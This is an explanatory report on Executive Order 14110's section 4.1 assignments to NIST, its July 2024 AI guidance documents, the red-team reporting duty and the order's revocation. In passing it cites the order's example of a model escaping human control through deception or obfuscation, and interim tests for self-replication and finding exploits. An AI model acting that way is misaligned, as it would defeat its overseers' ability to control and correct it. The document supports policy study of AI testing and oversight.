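# Executive Order 14110 and NIST's July 2024 AI Guidance

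## The executive order, NIST and the tasks in section 4.1

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was his main directive on artificial intelligence (AI). It gave federal departments a long list of tasks, many with deadlines counted in days. Several went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Department of Commerce that writes technical guidance. NIST counted nine, most with a 270-day deadline, on its web page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4.1(a) contained the main assignment, which was to write guidance on how to build, secure and test AI systems. On 26 July 2024, the 270th day, NIST released three final documents, one draft and a software tool. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

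An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the departments and agencies of the executive branch. Congress does not vote on it, and the president must rely on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already grant. Biden invoked both in the first line of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The text appeared two days later in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, also as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Section 4.1 requires the Secretary of Commerce to act and puts no duty on any AI company. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy, accordingly classes the order as applying mainly to government.

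### NIST and its two frameworks

NIST is closer to a measurement laboratory than to a policy office. Its staff calibrate instruments, supply reference materials, run time services and maintain the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's topic page on AI, describes its AI work as research, testing, guidelines and standards. The page's title dates from 2026. Dickey reported in *AI by any other name?* that Trump told agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but left the legal definitions unchanged.

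NIST publishes guidance but has no power to license, inspect or fine AI companies. Firms adopt its guidance because they find it useful or because a customer asks for it, and they may ignore it unless a contract or another agency's regulation makes it binding. Biden's order did not change this, so everything NIST was to write under section 4.1(a) would be voluntary.

Two existing NIST documents matter here, because the order asked for a supplement to each. One is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), numbered NIST AI 100-1. Congress had asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023 after a request for information, three workshops and two public drafts. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts:

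- Part 1 is about how an organization should think about AI risk, and sets out the qualities of a trustworthy system. Such a system works reliably and as intended, is safe to use, and can withstand attacks and recover from them. People can understand its outputs and hold someone responsible for them. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check.
- Part 2, the "Core", sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and responsibilities, and it runs through everything an organization does about AI risk. Mapping (working out the context and what could go wrong), measuring (assessing the risks) and managing (acting on them) can apply to one system at one stage of its life.

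NIST wrote the framework for any sector and any use of AI, so it is rather general and does not cover any one kind of AI in detail. It is under revision after the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still describes it as "intended for voluntary use".

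The other document is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), SP 800-218, a set of practices for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities and dealing with those that remain. NIST groups the practices under preparing the organization, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. *Artificial intelligence executive order directs NIST to develop 'companion' resource* (Friedman, 2023) notes that NIST had updated and finalized the SSDF in response to the 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. The SSDF is about code, but an AI model's behaviour also depends on its training data, and an attacker who tampers with that data can change the behaviour without changing any code.

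### Why the order came in October 2023

Biden wrote in the order's first section that he was acting because AI capabilities were advancing fast and irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, displace workers and endanger national security. Of the eight principles that follow, the one on safety is the most relevant to NIST's later work. Biden wrote there that safe AI requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", as well as ways to test systems and reduce their risks before anyone uses them.

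In July 2023 leading American AI companies made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust, which Biden announced at the White House with the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo. In the Department of Commerce release of 30 October, Raimondo described the order as "building on" those commitments. The order came out on the same day as a set of AI principles and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, and Raimondo was due to leave that week for the AI Safety Summit in Britain.

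According to the same release, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security would use the compulsory powers of the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most advanced models report how they test those models and protect them from theft. NIST would "lead technical work on AI safety". The two jobs depend on each other more than this division suggests, because a company's promise to test its model, or its report of having done so, means little without some agreement on what a good test is.

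### Clause (i): guidelines and best practices

Section 4.1(a) is an instruction to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through" the director of NIST, then Laurie Locascio. They were to coordinate with the Secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security and any other agency heads the Secretary of Commerce thought appropriate. The section has two clauses, (i) and (ii), each with a general instruction followed by lettered items. The items are introduced by "including" in clause (i) and "shall include" in clause (ii), so they are parts of the general instruction, and finishing all of them would not necessarily finish it. This matters most for clause (ii).

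Clause (i) first requires the establishment of "guidelines and best practices" for developing and deploying safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems. The stated aim is to promote consensus industry standards. These are standards that companies and other interested parties agree on in standards bodies, rather than rules that a government imposes. The clause then lists three items.

**Clause (i)(A)** requires "a companion resource" to the AI RMF for generative AI. "Companion resource" is not among the 33 definitions in section 3 of the order, so NIST could choose its form and length. Section 3 does define generative AI, as the class of AI models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce new synthetic content such as images, video, audio or text. The definition sets no minimum size, so it covers a small image generator as well as a large chatbot. It does not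 cover a model that only sorts loan applications into two groups.

**Clause (i)(B)** asks for a companion to the SSDF that adds secure development practices for generative AI and also for "dual-use foundation models". This second term carries much of the weight in section 4.1(a), and its definition has several elements. A dual-use foundation model is an AI model that

- has learned from broad data;
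- generally uses self-supervision, a way of training in which the model learns from the raw data itself (by predicting the next word of a text, for example) without labels from people;
- contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts;
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the country's economic security, or the health or safety of its public (one of these is enough).

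Biden gave three examples of such dangers. The model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. It might also escape human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The words "such as" introduce these examples, so other serious risks can count too.

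A model still meets the definition if its developer ships it with safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses, because the definition depends on the model's underlying capability. The order has no test for "easily," so some cases are hard to decide. The definition also has no threshold for computing power. The well-known figure of 10^26 operations comes from section 4.2, which used it as an interim trigger for companies' reports to the government.

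**Clause (i)(C)** calls for NIST to launch "an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks" for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm, for instance in cybersecurity or biosecurity. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models.) This is looser than (A) and (B), which call for "developing" documents. Because the verb in (C) is "launching", on a plain reading NIST could meet the deadline by starting the programme and producing the guidance and benchmarks later.

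### Clause (ii): red-teaming and testing environments

The opening text of clause (ii) gave NIST a substantial task of its own, which was to establish "appropriate guidelines" that would let AI developers run their own red-teaming tests. The guidelines had to include procedures and processes, and Biden wanted them especially for developers of dual-use foundation models. The task did not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. Section 4.2 also relied on the guidelines, requiring companies to report how their dual-use models performed in red-team tests based on them.

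The order defines AI red-teaming as a structured search for an AI system's flaws and vulnerabilities. According to the definition, this often happens in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. Dedicated "red teams" most often do this work, acting as an attacker or malicious user would to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. The definition is broad because the words "often" and "most often" allow a test to qualify without a dedicated team or a controlled environment.

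**Clause (ii)(A)** calls for guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models. This goes beyond red-teaming, because managing a risk includes what a developer does after a test finds a problem. The requirement is also looser, because NIST could meet it by "coordinating or developing" guidelines and did not have to write them all.

**Clause (ii)(B)** directed NIST to develop testing environments "such as testbeds" and help make them available, working with the Secretary of Energy and the director of the National Science Foundation, which funds research. These environments were to support safe, secure and trustworthy AI, as well as privacy-enhancing technologies, which are tools that reduce the privacy risks of processing data. The order defines a testbed as "a facility or mechanism" equipped for rigorous, transparent and replicable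 testing of tools and technologies, to help evaluate their functionality, usability and performance. The word "mechanism" allows a piece of software to count as a testbed, even without a building or computing cluster.

Congress had already given NIST a very similar job in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which directed it to establish testbeds for "robust and trustworthy" AI, as NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* records. Section 4.1(b) of the order gave a parallel task to the Department of Energy, which had the same 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds, chiefly for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats.

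NIST's summary of these duties, on its page about the order, differs from the order's text in two places. NIST describes the red-teaming guidelines as being for developers of "generative AI", but the order's term is "AI". The summary also omits clause (ii)(A), so anyone working from the summary will miss one deliverable.

### Matching the clauses to products

NIST itself linked its work to three of the clauses. *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, its announcement of 26 July 2024, presented two documents as the companion resources to the AI RMF and the SSDF. It also linked a new software package, Dioptra, to clause (ii)(B) by number. Dioptra lets a user try different kinds of attack on an AI model and measure how much each one degrades the model's performance.

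The link for clause (i)(C) comes from outside the government. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) treated the April 2024 launch of the NIST GenAI Challenge, a programme for evaluating generative AI, as a sign that work on this clause was under way. It did so in a public tracker of the order's tasks kept by Stanford researchers. The tracker's last status update was on 18 June 2024, five weeks before the release, so it does not assess the finished products.

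The draft in the package, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), has the weakest link to the tasks in section 4.1. NIST did not name a clause for it in the announcement. Its subject, the misuse of dual-use foundation models, fits (ii)(A) closely but only partly fits the red-teaming instruction at the head of clause (ii). The draft came from NIST's AI Safety Institute, which Raimondo had announced two days after Biden signed the order. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

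The fifth product, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5), is not in the table because it was written for a task in section 11 of the order, which covers international leadership.

| Clause of 4.1(a) | What it asked for | Product or programme | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i)(A) | Companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1 (final) | NIST's announcement |
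| (i)(B) | Companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | SP 800-218A (final) | NIST's announcement |
| (i)(C) | Initiative on evaluating and auditing capabilities | NIST GenAI Challenge (April 2024, outside the July release) | Stanford HAI's tracker |
| (ii), head | Red-teaming guidelines | No document of its own; NIST AI 800-1 (draft) comes nearest | Subject matter only |
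| (ii)(A) | Guidelines on assessing and managing dual-use foundation models | NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Subject matter only |
| (ii)(B) | Testing environments such as testbeds | Dioptra (software) | NIST's announcement, by clause number |

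## What the order could require, and of whom

Each clause in that table was a task, meaning an instruction from the president to a named official to do a specific thing, usually by a set date. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service summary of a later order by Trump, uses the word in the same sense. A task is binding because the president has authority over the officials who serve under him, so it can oblige a cabinet secretary but cannot by itself oblige a company.

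Section 4.1(a) placed the obligation on Raimondo, as Secretary of Commerce. NIST did the work because she had to act "through" its director. NIST (2023) described its role the same way in a request for information that December, writing that it was responsible for "contributing to several deliverables assigned to the Secretary of Commerce".

Raimondo had to coordinate with the Secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security, which gave them a say in the work but no veto and no responsibility for the deadline. The White House AI Council was the natural place to settle disagreements between departments over a draft. Biden created the council in section 12 of the order, under his deputy chief of staff for policy, to coordinate the agencies and see that they carried out the order on time.

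Section 4.1(a) mentions AI developers only as recipients of NIST's help. The red-teaming guidelines were meant to "enable" developers to run tests, and a developer who ignored them would not have broken any rule.

### Money, law and the courts

Biden limited all of these tasks in section 13, which closes the order. The White House text has three short provisions there.

Section 13(b) made every task "subject to the availability of appropriations", which is money that Congress has voted. The order itself provided no money. The U.S. Code authorizes spending on NIST's AI work, rising from $64 million for fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million for 2025, but Congress must provide the money in a separate act. An agency could therefore easily defend a late or thin product by citing a shortage of funds. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about Trump's 2026 order, which also relies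 on existing appropriations.

Under the same provision, officials had to act "consistent with applicable law". Biden could tell NIST what to write and by when, but he could not give it regulatory power that Congress had withheld. Section 13(a) left intact any authority Congress had already granted to a department or its head, which mattered once Trump revoked the order.

Under section 13(c), the order created no right that anyone could enforce against the government. If NIST had published nothing by 26 July 2024, neither a campaign group that wanted the guidelines nor a company that had planned its testing around them could have sued under the order to get them. Only the president, or someone acting for him, could enforce the deadline. People could still sue under other laws, for example to challenge a regulation that went beyond a statute. Both of the Trump orders that undid Biden's end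 with almost the same provisions, so section 13(c) is not evidence that Biden was half-hearted about AI.

### The reporting duty in section 4.2

Voluntary guidance can still acquire force if someone with real legal power builds on it. Biden provided for this in two places.

One was section 4.2. There he told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law under which the president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to make sure that American industry can support national defence. Within 90 days she was to require reports from every company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to do so. The companies had to report on

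- their training plans, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company protected them; and
- the model's results in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" under section 4.1(a)(ii), with a description of what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

NIST could not require companies to do anything, but through the last item, its guidance would have shaped what they had to tell the government under a compulsory power.

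Reports would start after 90 days, but NIST had 270 days to write the guidance. Biden therefore required companies, until the guidance existed, to include the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects: whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons; whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them; whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and whether it could replicate or spread itself.

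Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the interim threshold for reporting. (Section 4.2(b) also set a threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would take about 23 days to train this model.) The company has hired biologists to test whether the model helps novices with dangerous pathogens, and its own engineers have tested how well it finds software flaws, but nobody has tested it for self-replication.

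Before NIST's guidance, the company would report its training activities, its security measures, the ownership of its weights, its biology and software test results, and any safeguards it added because of those results. It would have nothing to report on self-replication and would still be in full compliance, because the interim list covers "any" testing "that the company has conducted" and does not require it to run other tests.

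NIST's guidance would change only the red-team part of the report. For example, if NIST had recommended a biology test in which one group of novices uses the model and a similar group uses only the internet, a company that had run the test would report how the two groups compared.

The text is less clear about whether a company that ignored the recommendation still had to run NIST's tests. The better reading is that running them remained a choice, because Biden wrote that companies must provide information about results, and in section 4.1(a)(ii) he wrote that NIST should "enable" testing. The order could also be read as requiring the tests, since the government cannot receive results that do not exist. If the tests were optional, then once NIST's guidance replaced the interim list, a company that went its own way could argue that none of its tests were "based on" the guidance, and so that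 it had less to report than before.

### What the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It then proposed a permanent rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September, 47 days after NIST's July release.

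The rule would have applied to anyone in the United States, and any American citizen or company abroad, who planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster above a set size within the next six months. They would have had to notify the bureau every quarter. The company in the example would email the bureau by 15 April about its plans up to 15 October. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have to keep filing until it had gone seven quarters in a row with nothing to report. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the rule would add a total of 5,000 hours of paperwork a year.

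To justify this under the Defense Production Act, the bureau argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and security software would need to build dual-use foundation models into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know how many such models American firms were making, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who used such models, and the bureau argued that red-team results would help it do so.

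The word "NIST" does not appear in the proposed rule. The bureau repeated the order's wording on red-team results almost exactly, but omitted the phrase about guidance developed by NIST from both its explanation and the text of the regulation. The explanation includes the four subjects of the interim list but does not indicate that they were temporary. The bureau also added a reporting item, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models or to national security concerns, and presented it as a requirement of section 4.2(a)(i), although the order contains no such item.

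The bureau gave no reason for leaving NIST out. The omission may have been careful drafting, since a regulation that depended on a document still in draft would have left companies unsure what to report. The change closed the gap in Biden's wording, because a company would have to report its relevant red-team results whether or not it had followed NIST. It also removed the only link between NIST's red-teaming guidance and a legal duty. The bureau could have restored that link in its questionnaires, since the rule let it ask about subjects beyond its own list, but the rule did not require it to.

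Did anyone treat NIST's July draft on misuse as the guidance that section 4.2 refers to? It had some claim to the role. NIST's July announcement did not name a clause for it, but the introduction to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) quotes section 4.1(a)(ii), including item (A), as the instruction behind it. So its link to that clause rests on more than subject matter. But the introduction contains no reference to the reporting duty, and the rest of the evidence points the other way:

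- NIST (2025), on its page about the order, listed the document as an "Initial Public Draft" next to three final reports.
- In January 2025 it was still a draft. NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) offered a revised version for comment as "responsive to" sections 4.1(a)(ii) and 4.1(a)(ii)(A).
- The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that companies had already notified it of their red-team results. It listed the institute's and NIST's publications separately, as "voluntary frameworks", and drew no connection between the two.

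The draft did not replace the interim list, which was probably for the best. The draft concerns deliberate misuse, so it would not cover a model that copied itself without anyone's instruction. If it had replaced the list, companies might have stopped reporting on self-replication.

The rule went no further than a proposal that autumn. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy collected in mid-November, recorded it as not finalized. The interim list therefore seems to have applied for as long as the order lasted.

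### The critical-infrastructure route

The other way NIST's guidance could gain force was through the regulators of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. Biden provided for this in section 4.3(a).

Under item (iii), the Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate the AI RMF, "as appropriate", into safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure owners and operators. These guidelines would still be voluntary. Under item (iv), the national security adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget had 240 days from the guidelines' completion to coordinate the agencies with authority over critical infrastructure. Those agencies were to "develop and take steps" towards making the guidelines, or suitable parts of them, mandatory.

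This would have worked differently from section 4.2, which required only a report to the government. An electricity company, for example, might have had to manage its AI risks in the way NIST recommended. The duty would have fallen on infrastructure operators, and would have reached AI developers only if they also operated infrastructure or sold to an operator.

Biden's instruction had several weak points. Agencies had to "take steps" but not to finish, and an agency would normally have to propose a regulation and take comments on it before the regulation could bind anyone. Each agency would also need a statute that let it regulate the matter, because section 13(b) applied here too. The instruction did not cover some of the most important regulators, because the definition of "agency" in section 3 leaves out independent regulatory agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and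 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Biden only "encouraged" these to consider mandates of their own.

The AI RMF is also the only NIST document that section 4.3(a) names. The guidance NIST wrote under section 4.1(a) might have qualified as "other appropriate security guidance", but NIST published the final versions in July 2024, after Homeland Security's April deadline, so Homeland Security could have included them only in a later revision of its own guidelines.

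There was also little time to move towards mandates. If Homeland Security had finished its guidelines on the last permitted day, 27 April 2024, the 240 days allowed for this would have ended on 23 December, four weeks before Biden's order was revoked.

### What revocation ended

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office with *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists it as item (ggg) among 78 of Biden's executive actions. The notes to the U.S. Code also attribute the revocation to order 14148. That order is easy to confuse with Executive Order 14179, which is entirely about AI, but Trump signed the latter three days later, and in it he refers to Biden's order as already "revoked".

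After the order was revoked on 20 January 2025, officials no longer had a duty under it to finish the red-teaming guidelines, collect companies' reports or turn the infrastructure guidelines into mandates. But the Defense Production Act, the statutory basis for the reports, was still in force, and the bureau traced its own authority to an earlier order, Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which is not among the 78 revoked. So the Commerce Department still had the power to ask companies for this kind of information, but was no longer instructed to use it.

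Revocation did not cancel what officials had already done, which Trump dealt with through two reviews. In order 14148 he told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review all the actions taken under the 78 items and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". In order 14179 he set up a narrower review for AI. His advisers on science and technology, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security were to examine everything that agencies had done under order 14110 and identify actions that conflicted with, or stood in the way of, a new policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as appropriate and as far as the law allowed.

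In Executive Order 14179, Trump singled out two documents for revision, both memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, and named none from NIST. It would have been hard to show that voluntary guidance was an obstacle to anyone, but an adviser who thought the government should not give such advice at all could still have pressed NIST to withdraw it.

### Did NIST's own statute keep the documents alive?

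The July documents may have survived because NIST never needed the order to write them. Congress had already given it authority over AI guidance, and a president cannot revoke a statute. NIST's notices support the claim that it already had this authority. The authority line of the December 2023 request for information cites both order 14110 and 15 U.S.C. 272, the general statute on NIST's functions. The January 2025 notice has an identical authority line.

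The more specific statute is 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, "Standards for artificial intelligence", which Congress enacted as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The U.S. AI Safety Institute relied on it in the July draft but cited the wrong title. A footnote gives the Act "as codified in 14 U.S.C. § 278h-1", and title 14 covers the Coast Guard. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), contains the same error. It has no legal effect, since the authority comes from the Act itself.

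Section 278h-1 has something to cover each of the tasks, though it is more often a permission than a duty.

| Task in 4.1(a) | Nearest provision in 15 U.S.C. 278h-1 | Duty or permission |
|---|---|---|
| (i)(A) Companion to the AI RMF | (c): develop and periodically update a voluntary risk framework | Duty, if a companion counts as an update |
| (i)(B) Companion to the SSDF | (b)(1): best practices on privacy, security and robustness | Permission |
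| (i)(C) Evaluation initiative | (b)(1)(E): auditing mechanisms and benchmarks | Permission |
| (ii) and (ii)(A) Red-teaming and dual-use models | (a)(3): support guidelines that promote trustworthy AI | Duty, in general terms only |
| (ii)(B) Testing environments | (g): testbeds, including virtual ones | Permission |

In its list of congressional mandates, NIST describes the 2022 provision on testbeds as a direction to establish them, but under the text in the Code the director "may establish" them. The section also does not contain the words "red-teaming", "misuse" or "dual-use". NIST can still fit its work on these subjects under broader words such as "safety and robustness", and it is hard to argue that it went beyond its powers.

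The explanation is right about legal power. Neither Biden nor Trump changed the authority Congress had granted to agencies, and after 20 January 2025 NIST could lawfully keep its documents in circulation, revise them or write new ones.

It explains less about why the final documents survived. NIST had already finished them when Biden's order was revoked, and a finished guideline does not need a continuing instruction behind it. As voluntary guidance, they also had no legal force to lose. Trump's order 14179 called for a review of actions taken under Biden's order, and there would have been nothing to review if all of those actions had lapsed with it. The companion resources would probably have stayed in place even if Biden's order had been their only basis.

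A president can still have a document changed when a statute requires it. The AI RMF has the firmest basis of these texts, since Congress required it and NIST published it nine months before Biden's order. It is also the one the Trump administration told NIST to revise in 2025.

NIST's separate authority matters most for unfinished work, and AI 800-1 looks at first like a good test of it. The second draft came out on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. NIST updated its web page, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 4 February, and the page still invited comments until 15 March. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was among those that responded, and its *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is dated 15 March, nearly eight weeks after the revocation.

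In the second draft, the Safety Institute added another basis for the guidance besides the statute, a national security memorandum that Biden had signed on 24 October 2024. Section 3.3(e)(ii) of the memorandum gave the institute a task much like the one in section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order, issuing guidance for developers on testing and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models. Trump did not revoke the memorandum when he revoked the order, but he asked his national security adviser to review all such memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

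The memorandum remained in effect until June 2026, when Trump rescinded and replaced it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Of the three bases the institute gave for its second draft, only the Act of 2020 remains, and it allows NIST to finish or drop the guidelines.

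## Companion resources for generative AI and secure software development

Before writing the two companion resources, NIST had to decide the meaning of a term the order did not define. It finished both almost six months before Trump revoked the order.

### What a companion resource is

A companion resource adapts an existing framework to a new technology without replacing the framework. NIST already had a similar resource in the AI RMF's "Playbook", a general guide to putting the framework into practice. AgencyIQ's *What life sciences companies need to know about NIST’s new AI guidance* also calls the Playbook a companion resource.

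NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024), the companion for generative AI, repeats items from the AI RMF and adds suggested actions beneath them. For example, in item 1.7 of the AI RMF's "govern" function, NIST asks organizations to have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely. The profile adds two suggested actions to this item, one of which is a list of things to consider when shutting down a generative system, including the emotional attachment that users may have formed to it.

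If NIST had revised the AI RMF instead of publishing a companion to it, it would have changed item 1.7 for everyone, including a bank whose only AI system scores loan applications. If it had written a new framework, organizations would have had to learn a second structure in addition to govern, map, measure and manage. A standard would have needed a requirement precise enough for an auditor to check, such as that the operator must warn users 30 days before shutting a chatbot down, and a standards body would have had to agree on it.

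NIST called both companions "profiles", but used the word in two rather different senses. An AI RMF profile applies the framework to one setting or technology, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. AI 600-1 is a "cross-sectoral" profile, which NIST wrote for activities common to many industries rather than for a particular user, so each organization still has to tailor it.

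An SSDF "Community Profile" is the SSDF's list of practices and tasks, enhanced for a particular use. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is a profile for AI model development that rewords some of the SSDF's entries and inserts new ones. NIST's AI 600-1, by contrast, only adds material beneath the AI RMF's text. SP 800-218A is therefore closer to a revision, though it applies only to AI, and version 1.1 of the SSDF remains unchanged for all other software.

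NIST also stated its mandate differently in the two documents. AI 600-1 describes itself as a companion resource "pursuant to" the order and cites section 4.1(a)(i)(A) in a footnote. SP 800-218A quotes Biden's instruction and adds, "This document is that companion resource." But its statement of authority cites the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 instead of the order. That law makes NIST responsible for security guidelines for federal information systems, so SP 800-218A had a statutory basis separate from the AI provisions in 15 U.S.C. 278h-1.

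### From a risk to its actions in AI 600-1

AI 600-1 begins with 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include easier access to information about chemical or biological weapons, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement, and people relying too much on a system's answers. NIST labels each risk with the qualities of trustworthy AI that it threatens.

The rest of the main text consists of tables of suggested actions. NIST arranged these by the AI RMF's subcategories, which are numbered statements under each function (such as Govern 1.7), rather than by risk. Every action has an identifier, such as MS-2.5-003 for the third action under Measure 2.5, and one or more tags that name the risks it addresses. The tables list 212 actions under 49 subcategories, with 58 actions for Govern, 39 for Map, 72 for Measure and 43 for Manage.

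One risk NIST identifies is "confabulation", better known as hallucination, in which a system confidently presents false content. NIST attributes it to the way generative models work. A language model predicts the next word from statistical patterns in its training data, and the resulting text can be false. The danger arises when people believe it. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

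A hospital that wanted to use such a summarizer could look for the confabulation tag, which 18 of the 212 actions carry. Among other things, these would have it

- set minimum performance thresholds and make them part of the decision to deploy (GV-1.3-002);
- avoid judging the system from narrow or anecdotal tests (MS-2.5-001), such as a good score on a licensing exam written for human doctors;
- check the sources and citations in the system's output, both before deployment and afterwards (MS-2.5-003);
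- keep a record of errors and near misses (MG-4.3-002); and
- retrain or retire a pre-trained model that performs outside the limits the hospital has set (MG-3.2-009).

This is a sensible sequence, but NIST leaves the hard part to the hospital, which must decide for itself what error rate is too high for medical summaries and how many summaries to check.

The tags are also an unreliable index. None of the 39 "map" actions has the confabulation tag, although it would fit two of them very well. In MP-2.3-001, NIST suggests comparing a system's output with data known to be correct, and in MP-2.3-003 it suggests fact-checking. NIST tagged both only with "information integrity", its name for the risk that AI makes misleading content easier to produce and spread, so a hospital that searched for confabulation alone would miss them. One action has a tag, "Civil Rights violations", that is not among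 the 12 risks.

### The working group that came before the order

More than 70 of the 212 actions are tagged for information integrity, and only four for environmental impacts. Tag counts are a crude measure because actions range from a single line to a paragraph, but the gap is large. The difference probably stems from the group that shaped the document.

The Generative AI Public Working Group was open to volunteers, who advised NIST through a virtual workspace. It had more than 2,500 members by April 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order*. The department also wrote there that NIST had developed the profile "over the past year", so the work began months before Biden signed the order. In its December 2023 request for public information, NIST encouraged respondents to consider the group's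 activities.

On its web page for clause (i)(A), *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST wrote that the group's work on a profile "supports fulfilling this EO assignment" and that it would combine this work with the responses to its request. So Biden's instruction gave a deadline and presidential backing to a document that NIST and its volunteers were already preparing.

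The group started early with an already narrowed subject, so its suggested actions leave out some subcategories. It concentrated on four matters: governance, testing systems before deployment, disclosing incidents, and content provenance, the ability to trace where a piece of content came from and who has altered it. The group was not asked to cover environmental impacts in the same depth. NIST writes that the suggested actions "primarily address these considerations" and that it may add the missing subcategories later. Provenance is closely tied to information integrity, which would explain why that tag is so common.

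NIST also chose to include only risks for which there was already empirical evidence, leaving out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. The 12 risks therefore don't include a model escaping human control, which was one of Biden's three examples of a dual-use danger.

### What changed between April and July 2024

The U.S. Department of Commerce counted 13 risks and more than 400 actions in the draft when it announced it in April. In July, NIST counted 12 risks and just over 200 actions in the final version.

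The missing risk is probably a mistake in the April announcement. The law firms Hogan Lovells, in *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, and Hunton, in *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks*, both counted 12 risks in the draft. Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, counted ten, but the article's list has 12 once two pairs that run together are separated.

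NIST renamed some of the risks. "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" became "Harmful Bias and Homogenization", and "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" became "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". NIST seems to have moved toxic language from the first category to the second, which now covers hateful and disparaging content. A footnote in the final document still uses the old name "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations".

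NIST cut the number of actions but did not explain why in the July announcement or in the introduction to the final version. Some of the cut probably came from merging actions, since many of those that remain are compound. GV-1.3-001, for example, lists nine factors for an organization to consider when it sorts systems into risk tiers.

Public comments probably contributed too. Hugging Face (2024), a company that hosts openly available AI models, praised the draft as "an extensive document" and organized its suggestions by risk and by action, so NIST had detailed reactions to individual entries. A list of more than 400 actions would also be too long for most organizations to use. None of this shows which actions NIST thought were redundant and which it thought were wrong.

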